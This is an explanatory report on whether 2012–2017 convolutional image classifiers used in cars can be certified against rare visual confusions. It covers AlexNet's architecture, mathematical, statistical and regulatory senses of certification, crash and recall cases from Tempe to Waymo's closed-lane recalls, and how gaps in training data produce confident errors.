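# Can AlexNet-Era Image Classifiers in Cars Be Certified Against Rare Visual Confusions?

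## The classifiers and what certifying them could mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or part of one, to one class from a fixed list, such as car, truck, pedestrian or stop sign. Since 2012 the best classifiers have mostly been neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers ("weights") that a training procedure adjusts using labelled photographs. This began with AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. It won the 2012 round of ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Within about three years, companies were putting similar networks into cars to pick out vehicles, people and signs in camera images.

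A confusion is an error in which a classifier gives an object the wrong class or fails to report it. A confusion is rare if its trigger is so uncommon that an ordinary test set holds few or no examples of it. For example, the trigger could be a car standing at an angle that hardly any training photograph showed. Whether anyone can certify a classifier against rare confusions depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what "certify" means, because engineers, statisticians and regulators use the word for different things.

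### From pixels to a class

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes eight layers of weights in between, five convolutional and three fully connected.

In the first convolutional layer, each filter is a block of weights 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colours deep. The program lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and records the sum. Then it shifts the filter by four pixels and repeats until it has covered the whole image. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps containing 290,400 numbers in total.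 The network learns the patterns during training rather than having them designed by hand. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that they are mostly edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Later layers apply their own filters to the maps from earlier layers, and so respond to textures and then to parts of objects.

Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, write the step from one layer to the next as

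M′ = φ(M ∗ w + b)

where M is the stack of incoming maps, w a filter, b the constant, ∗ the sliding multiplication and φ a function that the program applies to every resulting number. In AlexNet φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: φ(x) = max(0, x). It keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without some such bend between layers, eight layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose this particular bend for speed: a small test network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with the smoother function then in use. The choice later mattered for a reason they didn't have in mind, since a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, and verification tools exploit that.

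After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers comes pooling. The program slides a 3-by-3 window over each map in steps of two and keeps only the largest number in each window. This shrinks the maps and discards some of the information about exact position. The fully connected layers follow, two of them with 4,096 units each, and every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it. The last layer gives 1,000 raw scores, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, and the softmax function turns them into numbers that look like probabilities:

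pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

If a network has only three classes and scores car 5, truck 3 and bridge 1, softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These outputs always add up to one (here up to rounding), so a network without a "none of these" class must divide all its probability among the classes it has, whatever the picture shows. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the result unchanged, so softmax expresses only how far one class is ahead of the others. A high value for "car" therefore doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the cars in the training set.

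AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and one pass through it takes roughly a billion multiplications and additions. In the slightly smaller version that Dive into Deep Learning analyzes, the fully connected layers hold 92% of the weights, while the convolutional layers do 95% of the arithmetic.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on about 1.2 million web photographs in 1,000 categories, labeled by paid crowd workers. For each image, the training procedure compared the network's output with the label and adjusted every weight to raise the probability of the correct class. They added variety to the data by using random crops and mirror images of each photograph. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. On the 2010 contest's test images, the network's first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its top five choices 17.0% of the time.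 A variant entered in 2012 had a top-five error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

Two remarks in the paper bear directly on certification. The first is that a label chosen from 1,000 classes puts about 10 bits of constraint on the network, which is too little to fix so many weights without considerable overfitting, meaning that the network fits its training images and does badly on others. In total, 1.2 million images supply some 12 million bits for 60 million weights, so a great many different networks would fit the same photographs and disagree elsewhere. The second is that object recognition is so complex that "this problem cannot be specified even by a dataset as large as ImageNet". A certificate needs a specification, an exact statement of what the classifier must output for which inputs, and AlexNet's builders said at the outset that their data did not provide one. They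 relied instead on assumptions built into the architecture, for instance that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs in the image.

### Classifying, detecting, estimating

A label for a whole photograph is of little use on the road, because the driving system has to locate a car as well as detect it. Scale is also a problem. If the image from a camera with a 60-degree view is shrunk to 224 pixels across, a car 40 m away is about nine pixels wide.

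Detection deals with both. A detector proposes regions of the image, classifies each, and reports the ones that contain something, usually as labelled boxes. Unlike a plain classifier, it can miss an object entirely, either by proposing no region around it or by dismissing the region as background. Later stages of the system then receive no information about the object. For a car, this is often worse than a wrong label, because the car will still brake for a truck reported as a bus.

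A network can also estimate driving quantities directly, such as the distance in metres to the car ahead, without first identifying objects. Each type of network needs a different specification. A classifier must rank "car" highest, a detector must place a box that overlaps the car well enough, and an estimator must come within a tolerance of the true distance that someone has to choose.

### What went into cars

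The best-documented driving system built on AlexNet estimates measurements rather than classifying images. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) added a fully connected layer to the AlexNet architecture and replaced its 1,000 class scores with 13 numbers: the car's angle to the road, its distances to lane markings, and its distances to the cars ahead in its own and neighbouring lanes. They trained the network from scratch on 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of human play in the racing game TORCS. A short hand-written controller turned the 13 numbers into steering and braking.

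Chen and his co-authors set this approach between two others. In "mediated perception", which they say most industrial systems used, separate components recognise lanes, cars and signs, and a planner uses their combined output. In "behavior reflex", a single network maps the image straight to a steering command. They argued that the first computes far more than driving needs, and that the second gives the network too little to learn from.

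In the game, their car drove without collisions. Its estimates of other cars were reliable up to 30 m and became noisier from 30 to 60 m, where a car is a tiny spot in the 280-by-210 image. Chen and colleagues considered this good enough because the car never exceeded 72 km/h. For real roads, they trained a separate pair of networks on KITTI, a set of street recordings from a car with a laser scanner. On 2,200 test images, the average error in forward distance was 5.8 m, about the same as an older hand-engineered detector's, with slightly more false detections. All of this is research, done with a game, some smartphone video and recorded streets.

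AlexNet also appears in early material on NVIDIA's car computers, but as a speed benchmark. In a white paper on its Tegra X1 chip, NVIDIA (2015) presented DRIVE PX, a development platform with two of these chips and inputs for up to twelve cameras. NVIDIA wrote that driver-assistance systems of the time failed to recognise the same vehicle from a new viewpoint, and proposed deep learning as the solution. AlexNet appears in the paper in a chart of processing speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Tegra X1-Powered Drive CX and PX Automotive Computing Platforms* gives the figure from the launch, 30 images per second. A year later the successor, DRIVE PX 2, reached 2,800 images per second by NVIDIA's own number, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia’s Drive PX 2*. These benchmarks measure how fast the hardware could run AlexNet and don't show whether any car did.

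NVIDIA developed different networks for driving. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Drive PX 2 Autonomous Driving Platform With Pascal GPUs* describes the company's object detector, DriveNet, as nine "inception" layers plus three convolutional ones. Inception layers, which run filters of several sizes side by side, come from GoogLeNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2014. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe a steering network that had five convolutional and three fully connected layers, like AlexNet, but only 250,000 weights. Its output was a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. It was not trained to recognise objects. The NVIDIA team trained it on recordings of people driving, of which they had collected about 72 hours by March 2016, and took it onto public roads in New Jersey. They ended their paper by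 saying that methods to verify the network's robustness were still missing.

The suppliers of production systems also seem to have used networks other than AlexNet. Shashua (2015), in *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*, lecture slides by the co-founder of the camera-system maker Mobileye, cites AlexNet as background and lists obstacles to using deep networks in cars, which were very large, needed huge training sets and had not been designed to run in real time. Notes on another of his talks, Eyes of Things' *The Future of Computer Vision and Automated Driving by Prof. Amnon Shashua*, record that Mobileye developed its own architecture, which ran at 36 images per second on its EyeQ3 chip. The evidence on Tesla comes from two hobbyists outside the company who took its software apart. In a 2018 analysis, *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*, a Tesla owner found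 a much-enlarged network of the GoogLeNet type handling all eight cameras. Electrek reported that the other hobbyist, who read the program files, also found a resemblance to GoogLeNet.

Public sources show AlexNet in research prototypes, chip speed tests, and a simulated emergency-braking system that researchers tested for failures, but not in any car sold to the public. Production cars may still have used it, since manufacturers rarely publish their architectures. For certification, the exact model probably matters less than the convolutional layers, training on labelled images, and fixed list of classes that its whole generation shared. "AlexNet-era classifier" here means any network from roughly 2012 to 2017 with those features, including the classifiers built on GoogLeNet.

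Perception systems in 2026 cars differ from AlexNet-era classifiers. The teaching notes *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage* describe convolutional networks for each camera, followed by attention layers that learn to combine features from several cameras and moments into one picture of the surroundings. Some newer networks also estimate which blocks of space around the car are occupied, without having to identify what occupies them, and some systems are trained as a single network from camera input to steering. Other manufacturers add radar or laser scanners.

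### Three things "certify" can mean

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) on a dry road in daylight. Another car is stopped in its lane 40 m ahead, and the driving system must report it.

Certifying the classifier mathematically means proving a theorem about one network with fixed weights and one specification. A typical specification starts from a single photograph x₀ of a stopped car at 40 m and includes every image that differs from x₀ by no more than a small amount ε at any pixel. These images form the perturbation set. The theorem states that the network scores "car" higher than any other class for every image in the set. (Softmax can be ignored because it doesn't change the order of the scores.) Even if ε is a single step of brightness, each of AlexNet's 150,528 input values can go up, go down or stay the same, so the set can contain 3 to the power of 150,528 images, a number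 with more than 71,000 digits. The proof covers all of them, which testing could not do, but to a person they all look like the same photograph. The theorem doesn't cover the same car seen from two metres further left, or in rain. It also stops applying when the manufacturer changes the weights, which NVIDIA planned in 2015 to do by collecting failures from cars on the road and sending out retrained networks.

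A statistician might certify, with 99% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 stopped cars at 40 m when the encounters come from a stated mix of roads, weather and traffic. Rain and odd angles count in proportion to how often they occur. The statement allows some misses but doesn't identify which cars the system will miss, so they might all be one kind of vehicle that it never reports. The 99% confidence means that the method would produce a false bound in at most 1 in 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. This confidence is justified only if the test encounters were independent draws from the stated mix. If the car is sold in a country where the mix is different, the bound no longer applies.

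Certification in the ordinary legal sense means that an authority approves a vehicle or a system for sale or use. In the example, approval would mean that the manufacturer has met the applicable requirements, perhaps by having the car brake for a stationary dummy on a test track, or by submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Authorities usually approve the vehicle rather than the network, so the system may deserve approval even if the classifier misses the stopped car, as long as a radar detects it. An authority can ask for proofs or statistical bounds as part of the evidence, but people still have to decide whether the evidence suffices, and they can decide badly.

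None of the three implies another. A network could be proved robust around each of ten thousand photographs and still have a poor miss rate on the road, where the images are different. A network with a good statistical bound could still misclassify a particular car as a bridge after a one-pixel change.

### Test scores, images and hours

Developers usually report accuracy on a test set, but a figure such as 99.9% is not a certificate by itself. It proves nothing about images outside the set, and no authority is bound by it. It becomes a statistical bound only when someone states a confidence level and the distribution from which the test images were independently sampled. For most test sets, that distribution is whatever the collectors happened to gather, often in the same places and by the same method as the training images.

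Accuracy is also an average, so it can be high even if a network fails in rare conditions. The ImageNet contest used 150,000 test images. If a dangerous condition occurs in one image in a million, a set of that size contains 0.15 examples on average, and there is an 86% chance that it contains none. In that case, a network that always fails in that condition can get the same score as one that never does. A plain average also ignores the seriousness of errors, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as missing a car.

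Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024), in *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, take a more favourable view of test results. They doubt that anyone can compute quantitative risk measures for networks with many layers, and recommend judging a classifier by its counts of true and false positives and negatives, as an inexpensive and repeatable way to spot hazards. These counts are more informative than a single accuracy figure because they separate misses from false alarms. But they come from the same test images, so they don't measure how the classifier performs in conditions those images leave out.

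Even where the test images are representative, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. In *Deep Learning and Control Algorithms of Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran the DeepDriving set-up on their own test track in the same game and compared it with a modified AlexNet and a new controller. While driving, the original misjudged the distance to the car ahead in the middle lane by 6.2 m on average, and the modified version by 9.2 m. Yet the original collected 413 points of collision damage on one lap and the modified version none. The comparison isn't clean, because the new controller also received the exact positions of nearby cars from the simulator's sensors. But it shows that damage depended on the whole system, and that choosing between the two by the network's average error would have favoured the one that crashed.

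The remaining difficulty is that test results give errors per image, while safety targets are set in dangerous events per hour of driving. The network of Bojarski and colleagues ran at 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. At that rate, one error per million images means an error about every nine hours. Whether any of those errors is dangerous depends on how they cluster.

Go back to the stopped car. At 20 m/s and with firm braking of 8 m/s², the approaching car needs 25 m to stop. That leaves 15 m, or 0.75 seconds, or 22 images, in which the system has to report the obstacle. Now compare two imaginary classifiers:

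- One misses a stopped car in 1% of images, at random and independently. The chance of 22 misses in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁴, so this never causes a crash.
- The other is perfect except that one stopped car in 100,000 stands in a position that it misses in every image. If a driver comes up on two stopped cars an hour, and nothing else in the system catches the failure, this gives a crash every 50,000 hours. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that is 20 crashes a day.

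The second classifier is a thousand times better than the first when errors are counted per image. Real networks lie somewhere between the two. At the harmless end of the range, Chen and colleagues' car drove smoothly despite scattered wrong estimates because the controller kept correcting itself. Rare confusions tend towards the harmful end, because the strange angle or object that triggers them is still there in the next image.

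The hourly rate of such crashes is thus the product of three quantities: how often the car meets the situation, the probability that the misses then last too long, and the probability that neither another sensor nor the driver intervenes. A per-image error rate alone gives none of these. The percentages in early road tests have a similar weakness. Bojarski and colleagues reported that their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive. If each human takeover lasts six seconds, as they assumed in simulation, the other 2% comes to twelve takeovers an hour.

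## Recorded cases of misread road objects

The classifier that misses one stopped car in 100,000 was a hypothetical example. Real cases are hard to identify because a crash report describes what the whole car did, and several other programs process the classifier's output before the car brakes. A tracker links detections of the same object over time to work out its speed and direction. A predictor estimates where the object will go next, and a planner decides how the car should steer and brake. Any of these programs can also make a mistake that causes a crash, but the term "confusion" covers only the classifier's mistakes.

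For one fatal crash, the public record is detailed enough to follow the error through all four stages.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go, from first detection to impact.

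The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar (which measures distances with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined the three kinds of sensor and put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The class then governed the prediction:

- The software generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It could expect the same of a bicycle.
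- It treated an "other" object as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- It could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road, but only from her measured speed, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Also, whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to predict its path.

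The car was travelling at just over 70 km/h, about the same speed as in the stopped-car example, when its radar first detected Herzberg roughly 110 m ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 72 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the car's left |
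| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | other (lidar) | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software treated the lidar detection at 5.2 seconds as a new object, so it had no speed for it. A second later it reclassified the object as a vehicle, again without a history. By 3.9 seconds the object had kept that class long enough for the software to predict some movement, but it applied the rule for vehicles and predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. She was walking across the lanes towards the car's path. The class then alternated several times in about a second, and each change discarded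 the history again, as did the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again classified the object as "other", and the planner prepared to steer around it on the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right. After another 0.3 seconds the car no longer had room to pass, and the software registered an emergency.

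The car did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from causing violent and needless manoeuvres. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to respond to that situation by sounding an alert and slowing gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The operator had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

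The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually, so it needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h. When it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have been early enough for the car to stop, even with the wrong class. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the distance was about 22 m. The police found that the car's brakes could manage 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 m, so immediate full braking would have removed nearly all of the impact speed even if it had started slightly late.

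The evidence suggests that classification, tracking, prediction and planning all failed. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator oversight among the contributing factors.

The crash is limited evidence about AlexNet-era image classifiers. Uber's system dates from the end of that era, but the NTSB's data attribute every class change to radar or lidar, and Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. The classifier that misread her had a fixed list of classes, but it was apparently not an image classifier. According to the NTSB, the software never chose "pedestrian" because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". If that is right, at least part of the error came from an assumption by engineers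 rather than from a pattern that a network had learned wrongly. People crossing a road between crosswalks are also not especially rare.

The case also suggests that adding a "none of these" class may not solve the problem of forced choices. Uber's software had such a class, "other", but it treated unknown objects as stationary, so that label was about as harmful as "vehicle".

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's own claim about a case its engineers already knew.

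The Volvo XC90 came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking but not whether the car would have recognized her.

### Crossing trailers in Florida

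It is harder to say whether a confusion caused the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how a 2015 Model S hit a refrigerated semitrailer that was crossing the highway in front of it on the afternoon of 7 May 2016. The car had the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, with a camera and EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, so it falls within the AlexNet era. In *Investigation PE 16-007*, a report for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Habib found from the car's data that Autopilot was on, that the emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action.

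Tesla said afterwards that the sensors had failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky, which would count as a confusion. But NHTSA pointed out that manufacturers had not designed the emergency braking of the time to work reliably when another vehicle crosses the car's path. The system may have detected the trailer and still not braked for it. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way combined with the Tesla driver's inattention. As Electronic Design noted, the NTSB did not speculate about why the car failed to detect the trailer. Without a record of what class, if any, the software assigned to the trailer, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the classifier failed or a planning rule kept the car from braking.

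In a similar crash on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla drove under a semitrailer that was crossing the road at about 18 km/h, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Two such crashes suggest a systematic weakness with crossing trailers, but they don't show that the weakness is in the classifier.

### The moon, a truck and a billboard

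Tesla drivers have also filmed their cars mistaking other objects for working traffic lights. In a clip from July 2021, a yellow moon is low over the road, the car's display shows a yellow traffic light, and the driver complains that the car keeps slowing down. In another from that summer, a truck ahead is carrying unlit traffic lights, and the display shows a stream of signals moving towards the car. Other drivers have reported cars slowing for a stop sign printed on a billboard. These systems were newer than AlexNet-era classifiers, but they still sorted objects in the camera images into a list of known road objects.

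Unlike the evidence from the Florida crash, the clips show directly what the software took each object for, but they come without logs or an investigation, and a driver chose what to film. The moon looks like a plain confusion. The truck is less clear because it was carrying real traffic lights, and "traffic light" is arguably the right class for them. The software's error seems to have been treating them as roadside signals that governed the car's lane. The billboard is similarly ambiguous. A picture of a stop sign has the right shape, colour and letters, so anyone specifying "stop sign" has to decide whether a picture counts.

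### Recalls of driverless taxis

The most recent cases involve robotaxis, whose systems are newer still. The accounts come mostly from recall reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The companies write the descriptions, usually in a sentence or two, and often leave the cause field empty.

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo recalled the software of 672 vehicles, all with its fifth-generation driving system. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it listed four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

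- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit something. It also did not say that the software missed the pole or misclassified it. The software could have correctly labelled it "pole" and still scored it as harmless. The record is evidence of a perception error and a gap in the map, but not of a visual confusion. Waymo's description in The Robot Report, "a mapping and software issue", is no more specific.

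Some recalls describe planning failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. Cars in Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

Zoox's recall of July 2026 is more ambiguous. On 20 June an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene where the crew had not yet put out cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee guided it back out. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that the software, released since April 2026, "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in some situations. Zoox did not give a cause or say that the software had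 classified the smoke as something else. It says the software update "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, so the system could already recognise smoke in some form. Missed or late detection seems the most likely explanation, but Zoox's wording would also fit a slow response to smoke that the car had detected.

Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes come closest to a stated confusion. The first covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, lists six events in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered construction zones. Waymo thus described a recognition failure, which is a confusion, but did not explain whether the cars failed to detect the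 signs or detected them and misread their meaning. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo blamed wrong priorities among freeway hazards "and/or" a failure to recognize the construction zone, so planning, classification or both may have failed.

Waymo's remedy was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo had installed it on every affected car by the end of June.

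*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The new recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The last three incidents came days after Waymo had updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins also quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which describes both a recognition failure and a driving failure. He credits the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to the recall report. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It stopped driving on freeways after California banned it from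 those in the state, and in late November it was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The other recall Waymo filed that day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo did not explain the mechanism, but the failure looks more like the one in Tempe, where the software lost the history of something it had already detected, than like a visual confusion.

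### Patterns and missing counts

In most of these cases, the damage depended on a rule for handling the classifier's output. Uber's software discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object, and Waymo's map lacked an edge that would have kept the car away from the pole. A more accurate classifier would have helped in Tempe, and so would a planner that slowed the car when an object's class kept changing.

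The errors also came in clusters. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and five did so in Phoenix on another. Independent random errors would rarely cluster like this, but cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same road layout. The autumn events also show that fixing known failures doesn't always prevent later ones, although the published accounts don't establish how closely the later closures resembled the earlier ones.

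The rate of such confusions cannot be calculated from a collection of incidents alone, because it leaves out the times when cars responded correctly. Waymo reported eleven closed-lane events in about six weeks, but the reports do not include the number of closed lanes that its cars avoided in that time. A growing list of recalls does not prove that the software is getting worse, either. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls rose from 672 in 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, so the company could have had more than six times as many incidents with no change in the rate per car.

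The incident counts are also unreliable, since whether an incident is listed depends partly on whether someone filmed it. NHTSA cites posts on Reddit, Instagram and YouTube in a list of Waymo incidents. For the pole crash, it links to a YouTube video and notes that no crash report number was available.

Most confusions probably leave no public record because nothing happens afterwards. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test fleet since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. These counts leave out every pedestrian whom the software misclassified but who crossed safely. The same gap affects claims that an event is unique. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other smoke incident, but that result would be consistent with software that fails every time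 if its cars had met only one smoke-covered fire scene.

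## How gaps in the training images produce confident errors

Crash and recall reports seldom show what the classifier did. Researchers learn more by testing classifiers directly, because they can choose the images and see every score. They have traced many errors to a distribution gap, a difference between what the car encounters on the road and the training distribution (the mix of objects, positions, lighting and places the training images came from).

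### From training to a wrong label

Training lowers an average. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of image i, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

over all N training images. Suppose that 12 of AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs showed a vehicle lying on its side, and that the network gave the right class a probability of only 1% on each. Getting all twelve perfectly right would lower L by less than 0.00005. Raising the probability on all the other photographs from 90% to 90.005% would lower it by more. In practice a network with 60 million weights can often do both, because it can memorise the twelve pictures. But that doesn't give it a rule for other vehicles on their sides.

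A few situations make up most traffic data, while a great many others appear once or never. This imbalance is less visible in ImageNet because its classes have similar numbers of images, but nobody balanced the poses within each class.

The average also doesn't reflect how dangerous each error would be. Mirzarazi and colleagues describe a proposed remedy: train the network in the usual way, estimate the risk of misclassifying each example, and then use those risks to update the weights. Counting each of the twelve pictures a thousand times would make them matter, but no weighting can make up for a picture that isn't in the training set.

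Training also rewards any cue that predicts the label, including cues that don't belong to the object. Research summarised in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) found that networks tend to learn the easiest features that give correct answers, such as background or texture, which are called shortcut cues. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". A network in a car could similarly learn to rely on the tarmac beneath other cars to recognise them.

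Background can be a useful cue. People rely on it too, and Borji (2020) argues in *ObjectNet Dataset* that discarding it altogether would be unwise, since much of the success of convolutional networks comes from using it. It becomes a problem when an object appears against an unusual background, and a test set with the same pairings of object and background as the training set will not reveal that.

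Finally, the loss contains no term for images unlike any in the training set, so nothing in it constrains the output there, and softmax still divides 100% among the known classes. Suppose a sofa has fallen onto the road, and a network with three classes gives it these scores:

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
| truck | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| bicycle | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

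The network classifies a sofa as a car with 84% confidence. This particular mistake may be lucky, since the driving system will probably brake for a stopped car.

### How confident the errors are

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence follows from the architecture. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If all the pixel values of an image are multiplied by a growing factor α, the image crosses a limited number of borders and then stays in one region. There, the gaps between the scores grow linearly with α. Softmax depends on the exponentials of those gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. This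 holds for almost any starting image, as long as no two classes have identical weights in that last region.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and α can't grow forever. So Hein and his co-authors also tested the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including cars and trucks. They had to scale random noise images by a median factor of 8.1 for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

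Cameras rarely record random noise, so the results on ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things are more relevant. The network's average confidence in its top class was 95% on its own test images and 74% on photographs of classrooms, which fit none of its ten classes. The drop means that confidence partly reflects familiarity, but 74% is still far too high for a picture with no right answer. Hein and colleagues then trained networks to spread their probability evenly across the classes when shown noise images. This cut confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, but confidence on classrooms stayed at about 74%.

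### Four kinds of gap

Distribution gaps differ in what has changed between training and the road:

- **A missing class.** The object belongs to no class on the list, like the sofa.
- **A rare pose or position.** The class is on the list, but the training images hardly ever showed it this way, as with an overturned bus.
- **Changed background or lighting.** An ordinary car appears in fog, or against unfamiliar scenery.
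- **A different country or camera.** The local signs have other drawings on them, or the same signs look different through another lens.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses two broader categories. "Semantic" corner cases are new objects in an otherwise familiar scene, and "co-variate" ones are changes to the whole image, such as weather or an unfamiliar location. The two can occur together, and the team studied this by adding fog to an existing set of road scenes with lost objects.

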